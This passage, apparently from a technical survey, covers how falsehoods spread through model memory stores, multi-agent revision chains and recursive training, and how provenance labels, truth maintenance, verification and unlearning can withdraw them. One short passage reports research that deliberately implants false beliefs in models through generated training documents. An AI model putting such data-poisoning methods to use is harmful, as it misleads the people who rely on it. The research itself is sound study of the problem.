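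A majority filter admitted an answer to the store only if the answer agreed with most of the eight records the model had just read. The filter helped all five models when the store began mostly true and harmed all five when it began mostly false. If the store has only one true record, every draw contains at least seven false ones, so the filter rejects every true answer and the store can never recover. On seven further topics, three models without the filter ended with average false shares of 0.73, 0.75 and 0.93. With the filter, all three reached 0.99, because it discarded the corrections that had kept the better models' false shares lower. Filters in use often weigh other things besides agreement, so they may not fail in this way.

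The remaining remedy, which bears most directly on provenance, was to mark each record with its source and leave the model to interpret the marks. The researchers had predicted that the marks would do no harm in mostly true stores and would reduce both copying and takeovers in mostly false ones. Only the prediction of no harm held up, in four of the five models. In mostly false stores, the marks reduced takeovers in two models, fewer than the four the team had required, and reduced copying in three. The effects were large but inconsistent. One model's copying rate fell from 0.80 to 0.22, while another's rose from 0.31 to 0.58.

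A separate experiment varied how reliable the marks were. Stores ended least contaminated when the marks tracked the truth and most contaminated when they were misleading. Scrambled marks, which carried no information, gave an average false share of 0.86, closer to the result for misleading marks than for helpful ones. Uninformative marks can therefore do harm, at least in a store that is already mostly false.

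Source marks unsurprisingly helped little here. Nine of the ten starting records were false, so being an original record was no sign of being true. The model also had to work out for itself what the marks implied. A program that used the same information to count evidence roots, as in the Bayesian calculations above, would treat every answer the agent wrote from its records as a relay, so the count would stay at nine false roots and one true one for all 150 steps. That count would still favor the falsehood in this store, but in a store that began with one false record in ten, the falsehood would stay at one root against nine. Chen and colleagues did not test such a calculation.

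### Real facts, larger models and other ways of searching

Invented companies are a hard case because a model has learned nothing about them that could contradict what it reads. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata, using another real capital as the false answer. They first measured how often each model gave the correct capital without any records. When all eight records gave the wrong capital, models repeated it 71% of the time for places where they had been least accurate and 41% for places where they had been most accurate, compared with 100% for the invented figures.

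The real facts also gave a simple test of whether a rare error will spread. If a small share f of the records is false, a draw of eight contains a false one with a probability of about 8f. If the model repeats a lone false record with probability c, its next answer is false with a probability of about 8fc. This is greater than f only if c is greater than 1/8. In 353 of 360 runs that started with one false record in ten, the false share rose or fell as this rule predicts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured c in the same runs they used to test the rule. The falsehood also took over in only about 5% of these runs, so always predicting a fall would usually have been right.

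That 5% is still the most encouraging number in the paper. Gemma's stores of invented figures started with the same mixture and went wrong half the time. An obscure bridge is more like the invented company than like a capital city, because few models would know when it opened.

Larger models did no better on the invented figures. In stores where most entries were false at the start, the falsehood took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. The researchers had expected a combined rate below one half. Both models are old, and most of the other results come from open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, so current models may behave differently.

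How the program chose the eight records mattered more than the researchers had expected. Real systems rarely draw records at random; they rank them by similarity to the question. With similarity ranking, the takeover rate fell from 0.53 to 0.03 in mostly true stores and rose from 0.93 to 1 in mostly false ones. The question doesn't contain the figure, so the ranking doesn't favor true records over false ones. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight records at every step, so the model never read its own new answers and the store ended up roughly as it began. Replacing only some of the random draws with fixed records had a smaller effect. In mostly true stores, the takeover rate was 0.45 with no fixed records, 0.35 with two and 0.15 with four.

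A web search falls between these extremes. It returns much the same pages from day to day but also picks up new ones, and Druck and Smith found that their search retrieved the models' own articles more often than chance would predict. A ranking that favours newly written answers should bring the loop back, though none of these studies combined such a ranking with a planted falsehood.

### When agents revise each other's work

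In many systems, several models work on one text in turn. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own version. The researchers split every answer into claims and used reference facts and a judge model to score each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support.

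In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so the errors shrank instead of compounding. The researchers also matched claims in each answer with claims in the next.

| What happened to a claim in the next answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It kept the error | 21.3% |
| It weakened the error | 19.4% |
| It dropped the claim | 11.4% |
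| It made the error worse | 7.3% |
| It spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| It changed the meaning | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from saying less. Factual accuracy, a separate score, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains. A single model that searched outside documents scored worse on unsupported claims (0.352) but better on accuracy (0.815).

The comparison between first and last answers also mixes the effect of an agent's position with the effect of the model that filled it. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always wrote third. Llama may simply make fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains scored 0.26 to 0.27 if they ended with Llama and 0.33 to 0.34 if they ended with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.42 when it wrote first, so reading other models'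 answers seems to have helped it, but by less than the headline gap between first and last answers.

These chains differ from Chen and colleagues' loop in ways that favour correction. They lasted three steps at most, and a reader of the final answer would not see the earlier versions, whereas the loop kept every mistake for 150 steps. The agents were also different models writing about textbook subjects, so one could often correct another's mistakes. But none would be likely to know when a minor bridge had opened, and an agent given "1931" would have little reason to change it.

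## What happens when models are trained on model output, and do origin labels help?

A store keeps its old records, so somebody can still find the archive scan after a falsehood has become dominant. But a newly trained model retains only what its weights absorb from its training text. Anything missing from that text will probably also be missing from the text the model generates to train later models. Researchers study this loop by training a model, using it to generate data, training the next model on those data and repeating the process.

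### Why repeated fitting loses variety

The effect appears even in a model that consists of two numbers, a mean and a variance. Suppose the opening years of a country's bridges follow a bell curve (Gaussian) with a mean of 1930 and a standard deviation of 20 years, so the variance, its square, is 400. Each generation draws n years from the previous generation's curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these to define its own curve.

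The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the years from their own mean. That mean comes from the same years, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and on average the estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations the expected variance is

400 × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations, leaving a variance of 146 and a standard deviation of 12 years. The lost 254 equals the expected squared distance between the curve's centre and 1930, so the curve is too narrow and is typically centred about 16 years from 1930.

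The average of 37% is also a poor guide to how most chains end. About half keep less than 13% of the variance, and a minority that keep much more raise the average. Chen and colleagues, whose store experiments ended at opposite extremes, raise the same objection to collapse research in general, since a mean across runs is informative only if most runs end near it.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, and the expected variance then stays at 400. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance in a single chain still falls to zero with probability 1. Random rises and falls in the variance multiply, so they do not cancel. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. The centre also keeps shifting at random, so the expected distance from the original curve grows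 without limit.

Rare facts disappear in a similar way. If a fact appears in one document in a million, a random sample of a million documents has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample has nothing to learn the fact from, and neither do models trained only on its output.

All of this takes much longer with larger samples. With n = 10,000, the bell curve keeps 99% of its expected variance after 100 generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also conclude that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when samples are large. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that, at the scale of the public web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. That figure assumes that a very simple mathematical model describes real training accurately,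 and rare material would disappear long before everything else did.

### The demonstration in language models

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 after each block. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They ran the whole chain of generations five times.

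In one version of the experiment, no original text remained after the first generation. In the other, each generation also received a random 10% of the original text. Models in both versions got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but the decline was small when the 10% was kept. Schaeffer and colleagues read the results in an earlier version of the paper as showing that, even without the 10%, perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

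Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 1 mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and generation 5 drifted to something translated into more than 100 languages. Generation 0, trained on real articles, had already described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". Some of the nonsense therefore came from using a weak model, and repeated training on model output added more.

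The experiment also reduced variety by having the models write with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and so leaves out unusual text at every step. But the prompts came from the original articles, so every generation of models had some contact with real text.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the bell-curve example, and in the version of the OPT experiment without original text, each generation's data replaced the earlier data. Researchers call this set-up *replace*. In the alternative, *accumulate*, they add each generation's output to all the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of d inputs.

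The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected squared error, beyond the noise itself, is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from them. After n generations the error is

- under replace, E × n
- under accumulate, E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E.

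When each generation's data replace the earlier data, their noise adds in full to the errors already inherited. When the data accumulate instead, those added in generation i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

Accumulating also gives later models more data, which might explain the whole difference. To separate the effect of more data from that of keeping the old data, a third set-up discards the old data but has the latest model generate a replacement as large as the accumulated set. The table gives the error as a multiple of E.

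| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing generated sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More generated data slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the original data stops it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, each trained from scratch on short children's stories. Error rose under replace and stayed level or fell under accumulate. By the eighth generation under replace, a story contained the words "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" data in this experiment. Continued access to this fixed and fairly good collection of machine-written text protected the later models.

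### Whether accumulation is enough

Although the error in the regression example is bounded, the hundredth model is still 63% worse than the first, and no later model will be better than the first. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) explain that this is because accumulated data contains no more information than the original real data if every generated record derives from that one fixed batch. They also cite a finding that models trained on accumulated data do worse than a model trained on the real data alone.

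Accumulation did not fully protect every kind of model either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, error kept rising as data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The images still varied in major features such as gender but no longer showed glasses and accessories. Developers may also be unable to train on all the accumulated data. If they train on a fixed-size sample of it instead, error seems to level off in experiments, but in 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

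Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define it as a rise in average error, whether any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Four describe changes in the output: a loss of variety in general, a loss of rare cases, whole categories vanishing or blurring together, or the appearance of hallucinated material that was never in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

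The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not under another. In an experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because error had stopped rising. *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2024 paper by Dohmatob and others that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, maintains that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. That claim is compatible with bounded error if "collapse" means a lasting loss compared with training on real data.

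Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They do expect some rare material to disappear, but don't know how much. Schaeffer also helped produce the accumulation result, so this is not a neutral assessment, but the continued improvement of models since 2025 fits the forecast about average error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) is more pessimistic and describes collapse as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible. The claim of inevitability is correct when synthetic data replace the earlier data. When synthetic data are added to the earlier data instead, it is true only under the weaker definitions of collapse, because the error stays bounded even if no new real data ever arrive.

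### Giving real data more weight

New real data do arrive, and a developer who can recognise them can give them more weight. How much more was worked out by He and colleagues, who assumed that each round brings n new real records and m records generated by the previous model, and that the developer discards everything older. Privacy law may require such deletion, for example by limiting how long a company can keep customers' information.

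Let w be the total weight of the real records and k = n/m. Measure squared error in units of the error from one real batch alone, and let E now stand for the long-run error in those units. The real batch has error 1. The generated batch has the previous model's error, E, plus k from random sampling. In the long run,

E = w² + (1 − w)²(E + k), so E = (w² + (1 − w)²k) / (2w − w²).

This error is smallest when the weight is w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, and the minimum error equals w. With equal amounts of real and generated data, it is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. A developer without labels has to weight all records equally, which gives an error of (1 + k)/(2 + k).

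| Generated records per real one | Best weight of a real record, relative to a generated one | Error with labels | Error when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.270 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 0.095 | 0.502 |

Labels hardly matter when real and generated records are equally common, but with 100 generated records per real one they cut the error by a factor of five. He and colleagues prove the formula for the mean of a Gaussian and show that it also holds for large samples in a wide class of regression models.

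More generated data helps here because the developer has thrown away the real records and the previous model is the only remaining trace of them. A larger sample from that model recovers the trace more exactly. A developer who had kept the records would do better to use them directly. The advantage of labels in this table therefore depends partly on discarding data, which AI companies that collect text from the web have little reason to do.

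### When real and generated data look the same

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) analyses a situation closer to the open web, in which the developer keeps all data, new real data keep arriving, and nobody can tell real data from generated data.

Their assumptions are strict. Real records all come from one fixed Gaussian distribution, and the process starts with a batch of them. In round t, each new record comes from the current model with probability αₜ and from the true distribution otherwise. Given the current model, the records in a batch are independent of one another and of the past. The developer then calculates the ordinary mean and covariance (the counterpart of variance for several quantities at once) of all the records accumulated so far.

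The estimates converge to the truth exactly when this sum is infinite:

Σ (1 − αₜ) × (size of batch t) / (size of the pile after adding it).

Each term is the share of the pile that consists of new real records from that round. If every batch has the same size, each term is roughly (1 − αₜ)/t. When 10% of each batch is real, the sum is roughly 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model eventually recovers the true distribution even though 90% of the new data are generated. The real share can also shrink towards zero, if it shrinks slowly enough that the sum still grows without limit.

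Perfect labels would still help, because they make the requirement much weaker than this criterion. A developer who has them can average only the real records, and the error then goes to zero whenever the number of real records grows without limit.

| Real share of batch t | In round 100 | In round 1,000,000 | Converges without labels | Converges with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 10% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
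| 1/ln(t + 2) | 22% | 7% | Yes | Yes |
| 1/√t | 10% | 0.1% | No | Yes |
| 1/t | 1% | 0.0001% | No | Yes, very slowly |

In the last two rows, real records keep arriving forever, but the dataset grows so fast that the early errors never go away unless records are labelled by origin.

Where both methods converge, labels affect the speed. Turgeman and Tirer prove a result for a pile of N records built from batches of equal size, with a constant generated share α. When α is below one half, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, the same rate as with purely real data, though the error is larger by some constant factor. Above one half, it falls only as 1/N^(2(1 − α)). Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. With labels, doubling the data is always enough to halve it. In their calculations,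 a pile of a million records, about 100,000 of them real, was only about as informative as 100 real records alone.

The detector studies estimate that about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 were machine-written, which is less than half. If that figure carried over to training data, the theorem would suggest that labels could improve accuracy by only a limited factor. But web data is not Gaussian, and the average share across the web is a poor guide to the share for any one subject. For example, three of the four records of the bridge's date go back to a model.

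Results for image generators broadly agree with the theorem. When Turgeman and Tirer retrained one on mixtures of real and generated photographs, quality stayed above its starting level in every round as long as some new photographs were real. With a large generated share, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies the same type of generator without accumulation. If each round uses a share r of new real data, the contribution of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − r)²ᵐ. After ten rounds, about 12% of the contribution remains with 10% real data, and about a millionth with 50%. If every round also adds new errors of a certain size, the total error never reaches zero.

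Labelling data only as "real" or "generated" can also be too crude. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether any path leads to it from a model that receives no information from stable sources. A model trained entirely on generated data can therefore be safe if the model that produced the data learned from stable sources. To check this, the developer needs the data's full chain of origins, but the label covers only the most recent step.

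### Good on average, wrong about the bridge

These theorems are about how far a whole distribution has drifted, and one false claim can persist with little effect on that measure. If a test has 10,000 questions and one is about the bridge, a wrong date lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. The next generation could do better on the other questions and still give the wrong year.

Losing variety does not reliably remove falsehoods either. In the simplest version of the loop, each generation resamples the previous generation's statements until only one version of a fact is left. Shumailov and colleagues note that each version's probability of being the one left equals its original share. A false date with 10% of the mentions would disappear in 90% of such chains and become the only date in the other 10%. Real models do not copy this evenly, as the store experiments showed.

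A single round of training can turn a model's false guess into a claim stored in its weights. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined post-training, the later stage of training, meant to improve reasoning. When this training reinforced answers containing the model's own hallucinations, the model's recall of them rose by 4.83% on average, a small increase for one round. The effect was strongest for hallucinations on the hardest questions, and it occurred even when the model had retracted the claim later in the same answer. After the training, the model was also less likely to abstain.

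Researchers can also implant a falsehood on purpose. The 2025 study *Believe It or Not* trained models on generated documents that treated a chosen false statement, such as a bad baking tip, as true. Invented conversations worked as well as documents if the model trained on both sides, and less well if it trained only on the assistant's replies. Repeating a false statement in varied contexts was therefore enough to teach it to a model, and popular errors on the web are repeated in the same way.

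These two experiments cover how a falsehood gets into a model. How long it lasts over several generations depends on what the new data contain. In the theorems, "real" data are data drawn from the true distribution, which is not the same as data written by people. The blog post about the bridge, with its copied date, would not count as real. New human writing corrects the date only if somebody has checked independent evidence.

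### Selecting data by quality

Developers can also select data by checking it, regardless of its origin. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data trained better models than the unchecked set and, in some settings, better models than the full human-written dataset. Developers who excluded all machine-written data would lose this data too.

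In a theoretical study of linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that the benefit of checking generated data depends on the checker's bias, its strictness and the amount of generated data. Over repeated rounds of training, *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a model to score generated solutions to mathematics problems and kept the good ones. Performance improved and then declined when the amount of data stayed the same in every round. It rose more steadily when the amount increased from round to round, though it sometimes fell after very long training.

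A filter can even cause the loss of variety it is meant to prevent. Institutions such as hospitals may be able to compare generated records only with those of their own patients. The filter then keeps records that resemble those patients' and removes valid records of other kinds. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that such selection drives the variance to zero even when data accumulate.

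For the bell curve of opening years, a formula they quote implies that accumulating 100 records per generation without a filter preserves about 98% of the variance indefinitely. If a filter keeps only the half of the generated years closest to the mean, the years that pass have only 14% of the variance of the curve they came from. After 100 generations of adding such years to the data, about 2% of the original variance is left, even with very large samples. The oldest and newest bridges have almost disappeared from the data, even though every rejected year might have been correct.

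Selecting for variety has the opposite effect. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that image generators trained repeatedly on their own output produced new pictures at first but later only copied their training data. The pictures had gathered into tight clusters, which are easier to memorise. Choosing a more varied subset of pictures for each round of training slowed the decline. But unusual statements include errors as well as rare truths, so such a filter would need a separate accuracy check if it were applied to factual claims.

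*It's All Training* (2026) builds such a check into the data. Its training set is entirely machine-written, but every fact the model is supposed to memorise comes from a real Wikipedia passage. The paper argues that methods without this safeguard pass one model's hallucinations on to the next. Like other checks against sources, this one would accept the model's guess about the bridge if the wiki page served as the passage.

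## Can a false claim be withdrawn along with everything built on it?

Suppose the keeper of the bridge store learns that the model was guessing when it gave 1931. Inside the store, one substitution is enough to withdraw the guess. The answer to whether the bridge is older than the tunnel has the label 3mt + at, and setting m to 0 gives

3·0·t + at = at.

The three derivations that depend on the guess disappear, and the one that depends on the archive scan remains. The answer is still "yes", but its probability falls from 0.792 to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Making the same substitution in every other stored label withdraws the guess from every other result that used it.

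Deleting a record is much less effective, as the table shows.

| What the keeper does | Label of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3mt + at | 0.792 |
| Deletes the blog post | 2mt + at | 0.792 |
| Deletes the model's summary but not its copies | 2mt + at | 0.792 |
| Sets m to 0 | at | 0.54 |
| Sets m to 0 when the copies have their own tokens, w and b | wt + bt + at | 0.868 |

Even deleting the original summary has no effect while a copy remains. In the last row, nobody recorded the copying, so the wiki page and the blog post still count as witnesses, each with probability 0.7.

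Marking the summary as withdrawn is also better than erasing it. If another site republishes the wiki page next year, the keeper can trace the copy to m, which is already 0. Without that entry, the copy would look like a new source.

### Truth maintenance systems

AI researchers worked on withdrawal decades before provenance polynomials existed. A truth maintenance system records the steps a reasoning program took to reach its conclusions, so that the program can withdraw any conclusion that loses its support. In Jon Doyle's 1979 system, every statement is either "in" or "out". The system stores each reasoning step as a justification with two lists of statements. A justification is valid when every statement on the first list is in and every statement on the second is out. The second list allows defaults, such as "the bridge opened in 1931 unless a document contradicts this".

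A statement is "in" if it has a valid justification that doesn't depend on the statement itself. Two pages that cite only each other are therefore both "out", just as they both get the label 0 in the equations for circular citations.

De Kleer (1986) objected in *An Assumption-based TMS* that such a system can consider only one state of affairs at a time. To compare what follows from the summary with what follows from the scan, the keeper would have to switch one off, wait for the system to relabel everything, and then work out how to return to the earlier state. A single statement might switch between "in" and "out" many times before the system settled.

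De Kleer's alternative was to label each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The labels have to meet four conditions:

- Consistent: no set contains a known contradiction.
- Sound: the statement follows from each set.
- Complete: any other consistent set from which the statement follows contains one of the listed sets.
- Minimal: no listed set contains another.

If the tokens are the assumptions, the label of "the bridge is older" is {m, t} and {a, t}. Why-provenance gives the same two sets and calculates them in the same way. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) defines the 0 of why-provenance as a collection with no sets and the 1 as a collection containing only the empty set. De Kleer used the same two labels, the first for a statement with no support and the second for a premise that always holds.

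One difference from why-provenance is that de Kleer's label leaves out any set that contains another listed set. For the wiki's circular citation, why-provenance keeps both {m} and {m, r}, while de Kleer's label lists only {m}. The true-or-false formula also drops the larger sets, so de Kleer's label is a lineage written as a list, as long as no assumptions conflict.

The consistency condition handles conflicts. Suppose a guidebook, with token g, dates the bridge to 1937, and somebody combines the two dates into a claim that the bridge opened in 1931 and reopened in 1937 after repairs. That claim has the label {m, g}. Once the keeper records that m and g contradict each other, the claim loses its only set and is no longer supported. Conclusions that use only one date keep their labels, and the keeper doesn't have to decide yet which date is wrong.

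The program checks whether a statement survives the withdrawal of m by looking in the statement's label for a set without m. Withdrawal doesn't change the label, so the summary is just as easy to reinstate if the model turns out to have had a source.

The labels also help to locate a fault. De Kleer used them to troubleshoot electronic circuits, where the assumptions are that the individual components work. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the components that the prediction depends on must be faulty. Suppose a dated photograph proves that the tunnel opened before the bridge. Then {m, t} and {a, t} must each contain an unsound record, so either the tunnel record is unsound or the summary and the scan both are. Before the photograph, the first possibility had a probability of 0.1, since the tunnel record was the most reliable of the three, and the second had a probability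 of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The photograph rules out the 79.2% of cases in which the answer had a sound derivation. Dividing by the remaining 0.208 raises the two probabilities to 0.48 and 0.58, which add up to more than 1 because both possibilities can be true at once.

The drawback is that the labels can grow very large, since n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets. In the earlier example of 20 layers of web pages, the last layer's claim would have about a million minimal sets if every page were a separate assumption, but only one if the keeper has recorded that the pages are relays.

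### Withdrawal in an agent's memory

Some of today's agent memories discard the records that withdrawal requires. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare their own company's product with ten other systems and list three that lose track of sources: Mem0, which loses them when it updates a fact; Memobase, which deletes the original messages after processing them; and Mastra's memory, which drops sources when it condenses its log. Their description of competitors may not be entirely fair, but overwriting is an obstacle to withdrawal, because nobody can trace what depended on an entry that no longer exists.

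*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance to notes written in ordinary language. In its example, a trip-planning agent has a note that Hotel X has rooms. The note supports a recommendation, which the agent uses in a booking decision. When the agent learns that the hotel is full, a model compares this news with the stored notes and finds the outdated one, which PACMI marks "superseded". An ordinary program then follows the links from that note, marking the recommendation "needs verification" and the decision "historical only". Another note about hotels stays active, even if its wording is similar, because no link leads to it from the outdated note. PACMI erases nothing, so the agent can still report what it previously recorded.

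Each of the test's 100 cases had one question about the current situation, one based on the wrong assumption that the old information still held, and one about the past. PACMI got 3 of the 300 answers wrong, compared with 29 for the best alternative. A system that rewrote notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly.

Spreading invalidity along the links contributed little to this result. Without that step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0574). The p-value also implies that the simpler version correctly answered all three questions the full version missed. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, reducing overall accuracy from 99% to 83%.

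The effect was small partly because the memories were small. Each contained six old notes, and the answering model was given up to five entries at once, nearly always including the new information, so it could often infer without the mark that the recommendation was out of date. In a memory with thousands of notes, a search might retrieve an obsolete recommendation without the note that explains why it is obsolete. The mark would then matter more, though Wang and colleagues have not tested this.

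People also supplied all the links in advance. A working agent would have to record them itself, and the audits of agent memories described earlier found that recorded sources are often incomplete.

PACMI's links also don't distinguish "and" from "or". The test could not reveal this weakness because every note that depended on outdated information really was affected. In the bridge store, withdrawing the summary would mark the answer about the tunnel as needing verification, even though the scan still supports it, and would mark anything that used the answer as historical. The label 3mt + at avoids both mistakes.

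### Choosing which record to check

Someone has to discover that a claim is false before anyone can withdraw it, and checking every record takes a lot of work. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) uses provenance to decide which records to check again. Suppose a database lists ten companies that someone founded. If one of those records is almost certainly right, that person is almost certainly a founder, and there is no need to check the other nine to establish that.

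The method starts with a lightweight check that labels each record correct or incorrect and estimates the chance that each label is wrong. It then considers every combination of wrong labels that would make the query's answer wrong, and calculates in each case how likely the check would be to produce the labels it gave. The highest of these likelihoods is the answer's maximal error score.

Take the bridge store before anyone knows about the guess. Say the first check labels all three base records correct, with a 0.3 chance of error for the summary, 0.4 for the scan and 0.1 for the tunnel record. The two likeliest ways for the answer to be wrong are:

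| Records that are actually wrong | Likelihood of the labels |
|---|---|
| Only the tunnel record | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042 |
| The summary and the scan | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108 |

The score is therefore 0.108. If a better check confirms the summary and reduces its chance of error to 0.01, the score falls to 0.059. If the better check confirms the tunnel record instead, the score rises to 0.119, because a trustworthy tunnel label fits slightly better with the case in which the summary and the scan are both wrong. Schreiber and Amsterdamer call such records "risky" and avoid checking them on their own.

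The rise comes from looking only at the worst case. If the chances of error are also the chances that the records are unsound, confirming the tunnel record lowers the ordinary probability of a wrong answer from 0.208 to 0.129. Confirming the summary instead lowers it to 0.104, so it is better to check the summary first by both measures.

The full procedure repeatedly picks the answer with the highest score, sends one or more of its records to a better checker and recalculates, until the score is low enough or the money runs out. One trial used NELL, a database of facts that a program collected from the web, and a query that links sports teams, sports and leagues through athletes and depends on 322 records. A small Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, made the first check, and the procedure then distributed 100 human votes among the records. The system accepted 96.6% of the correct answers,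 up from 90%, and no false ones.

In another trial on the same query, a program that looks for unusual records made the first check, and the procedure could make 100 calls to Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model. Checking every record would have taken more than three times as many calls. The share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 96.1% to 100%, but the system still missed a sixth of the correct answers.

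On all 16 simulated queries, the procedure reduced the worst-case score more than random checking and three simple rules did, as expected, since it was designed to reduce that score. Accuracy is a more informative comparison. Schreiber and Amsterdamer ran each method 100 times and compared the accuracy of the worst runs on 14 queries. When every initial label was wrong, their procedure did best on 12. With a more ordinary mixture of errors, it did best on eight, tied on two and lost to a simpler rule on four.

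The calculation also assumes that labelling errors are independent, which unrecorded copying can violate. If the wiki page and the blog post had their own tokens and the same 0.3 chance of error, the bridge's date could make the answer wrong only if all four records of it were wrong, which gives a likelihood of 0.3³ × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.010. A wrong tunnel record would give 0.7³ × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.021. Confirming the summary would now raise the score and confirming the tunnel record would lower it, so a checker following the procedure would check the tunnel record and not the guess.

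### Removing an example from a trained model

The keeper can't set a token to 0 on someone else's website. The wiki editor and the blogger may ignore a request for a correction, as Grokipedia did for months with thousands of suggested edits. A claim that a model learned in training is even harder to remove, because the model's weights carry no record of which ones depend on the blog post.

For very simple models, provenance can supply that information. Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, gave every training example a token and carried the tokens through the training of linear and logistic regression models. (Logistic regression predicts a category, such as "spam" or "not spam", from a weighted sum.) The trained weights then take a form such as

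w = (p²q ∗ u) + (qr⁴ ∗ v) + (ps ∗ z),

where p, q, r and s are the tokens of four examples, and u, v and z are lists of numbers that the examples contributed. To remove the third example, set r to 0 and the other tokens to 1. The middle term disappears, leaving w = u + z.

This works because each training step in linear regression only adds and multiplies, the two operations that provenance polynomials can represent. Logistic regression also uses a curve, which PrIU replaces with short straight segments. In practice, PrIU saves the examples' combined contribution to each step rather than writing out the polynomials. It then subtracts the removed examples' part and recalculates the weights.

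For small deletions, PrIU was up to about 100 times as fast as retraining for linear regression and 23 times as fast for logistic regression. The updated models were as accurate as retrained ones, even after 20% of the examples were removed. An influence estimate was faster than PrIU but much less accurate when many examples were removed at once. But for data with tens of thousands of mostly empty columns, PrIU cut retraining time by only about 10%. On a set of small photographs, it was 2.6 times as fast as retraining but used more than 30 times as much memory.

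Those demands make it unlikely that the method could work for a language model. The photograph model had about 30,000 weights, while language models have billions, arranged in many layers with nonlinear functions between them. The developer would also have to find every document that repeats the date.

### Unlearning in language models

Retraining a language model for every error would be far too expensive. Developers can instead try unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Many methods do this with a little extra training that makes the unwanted answers less likely.

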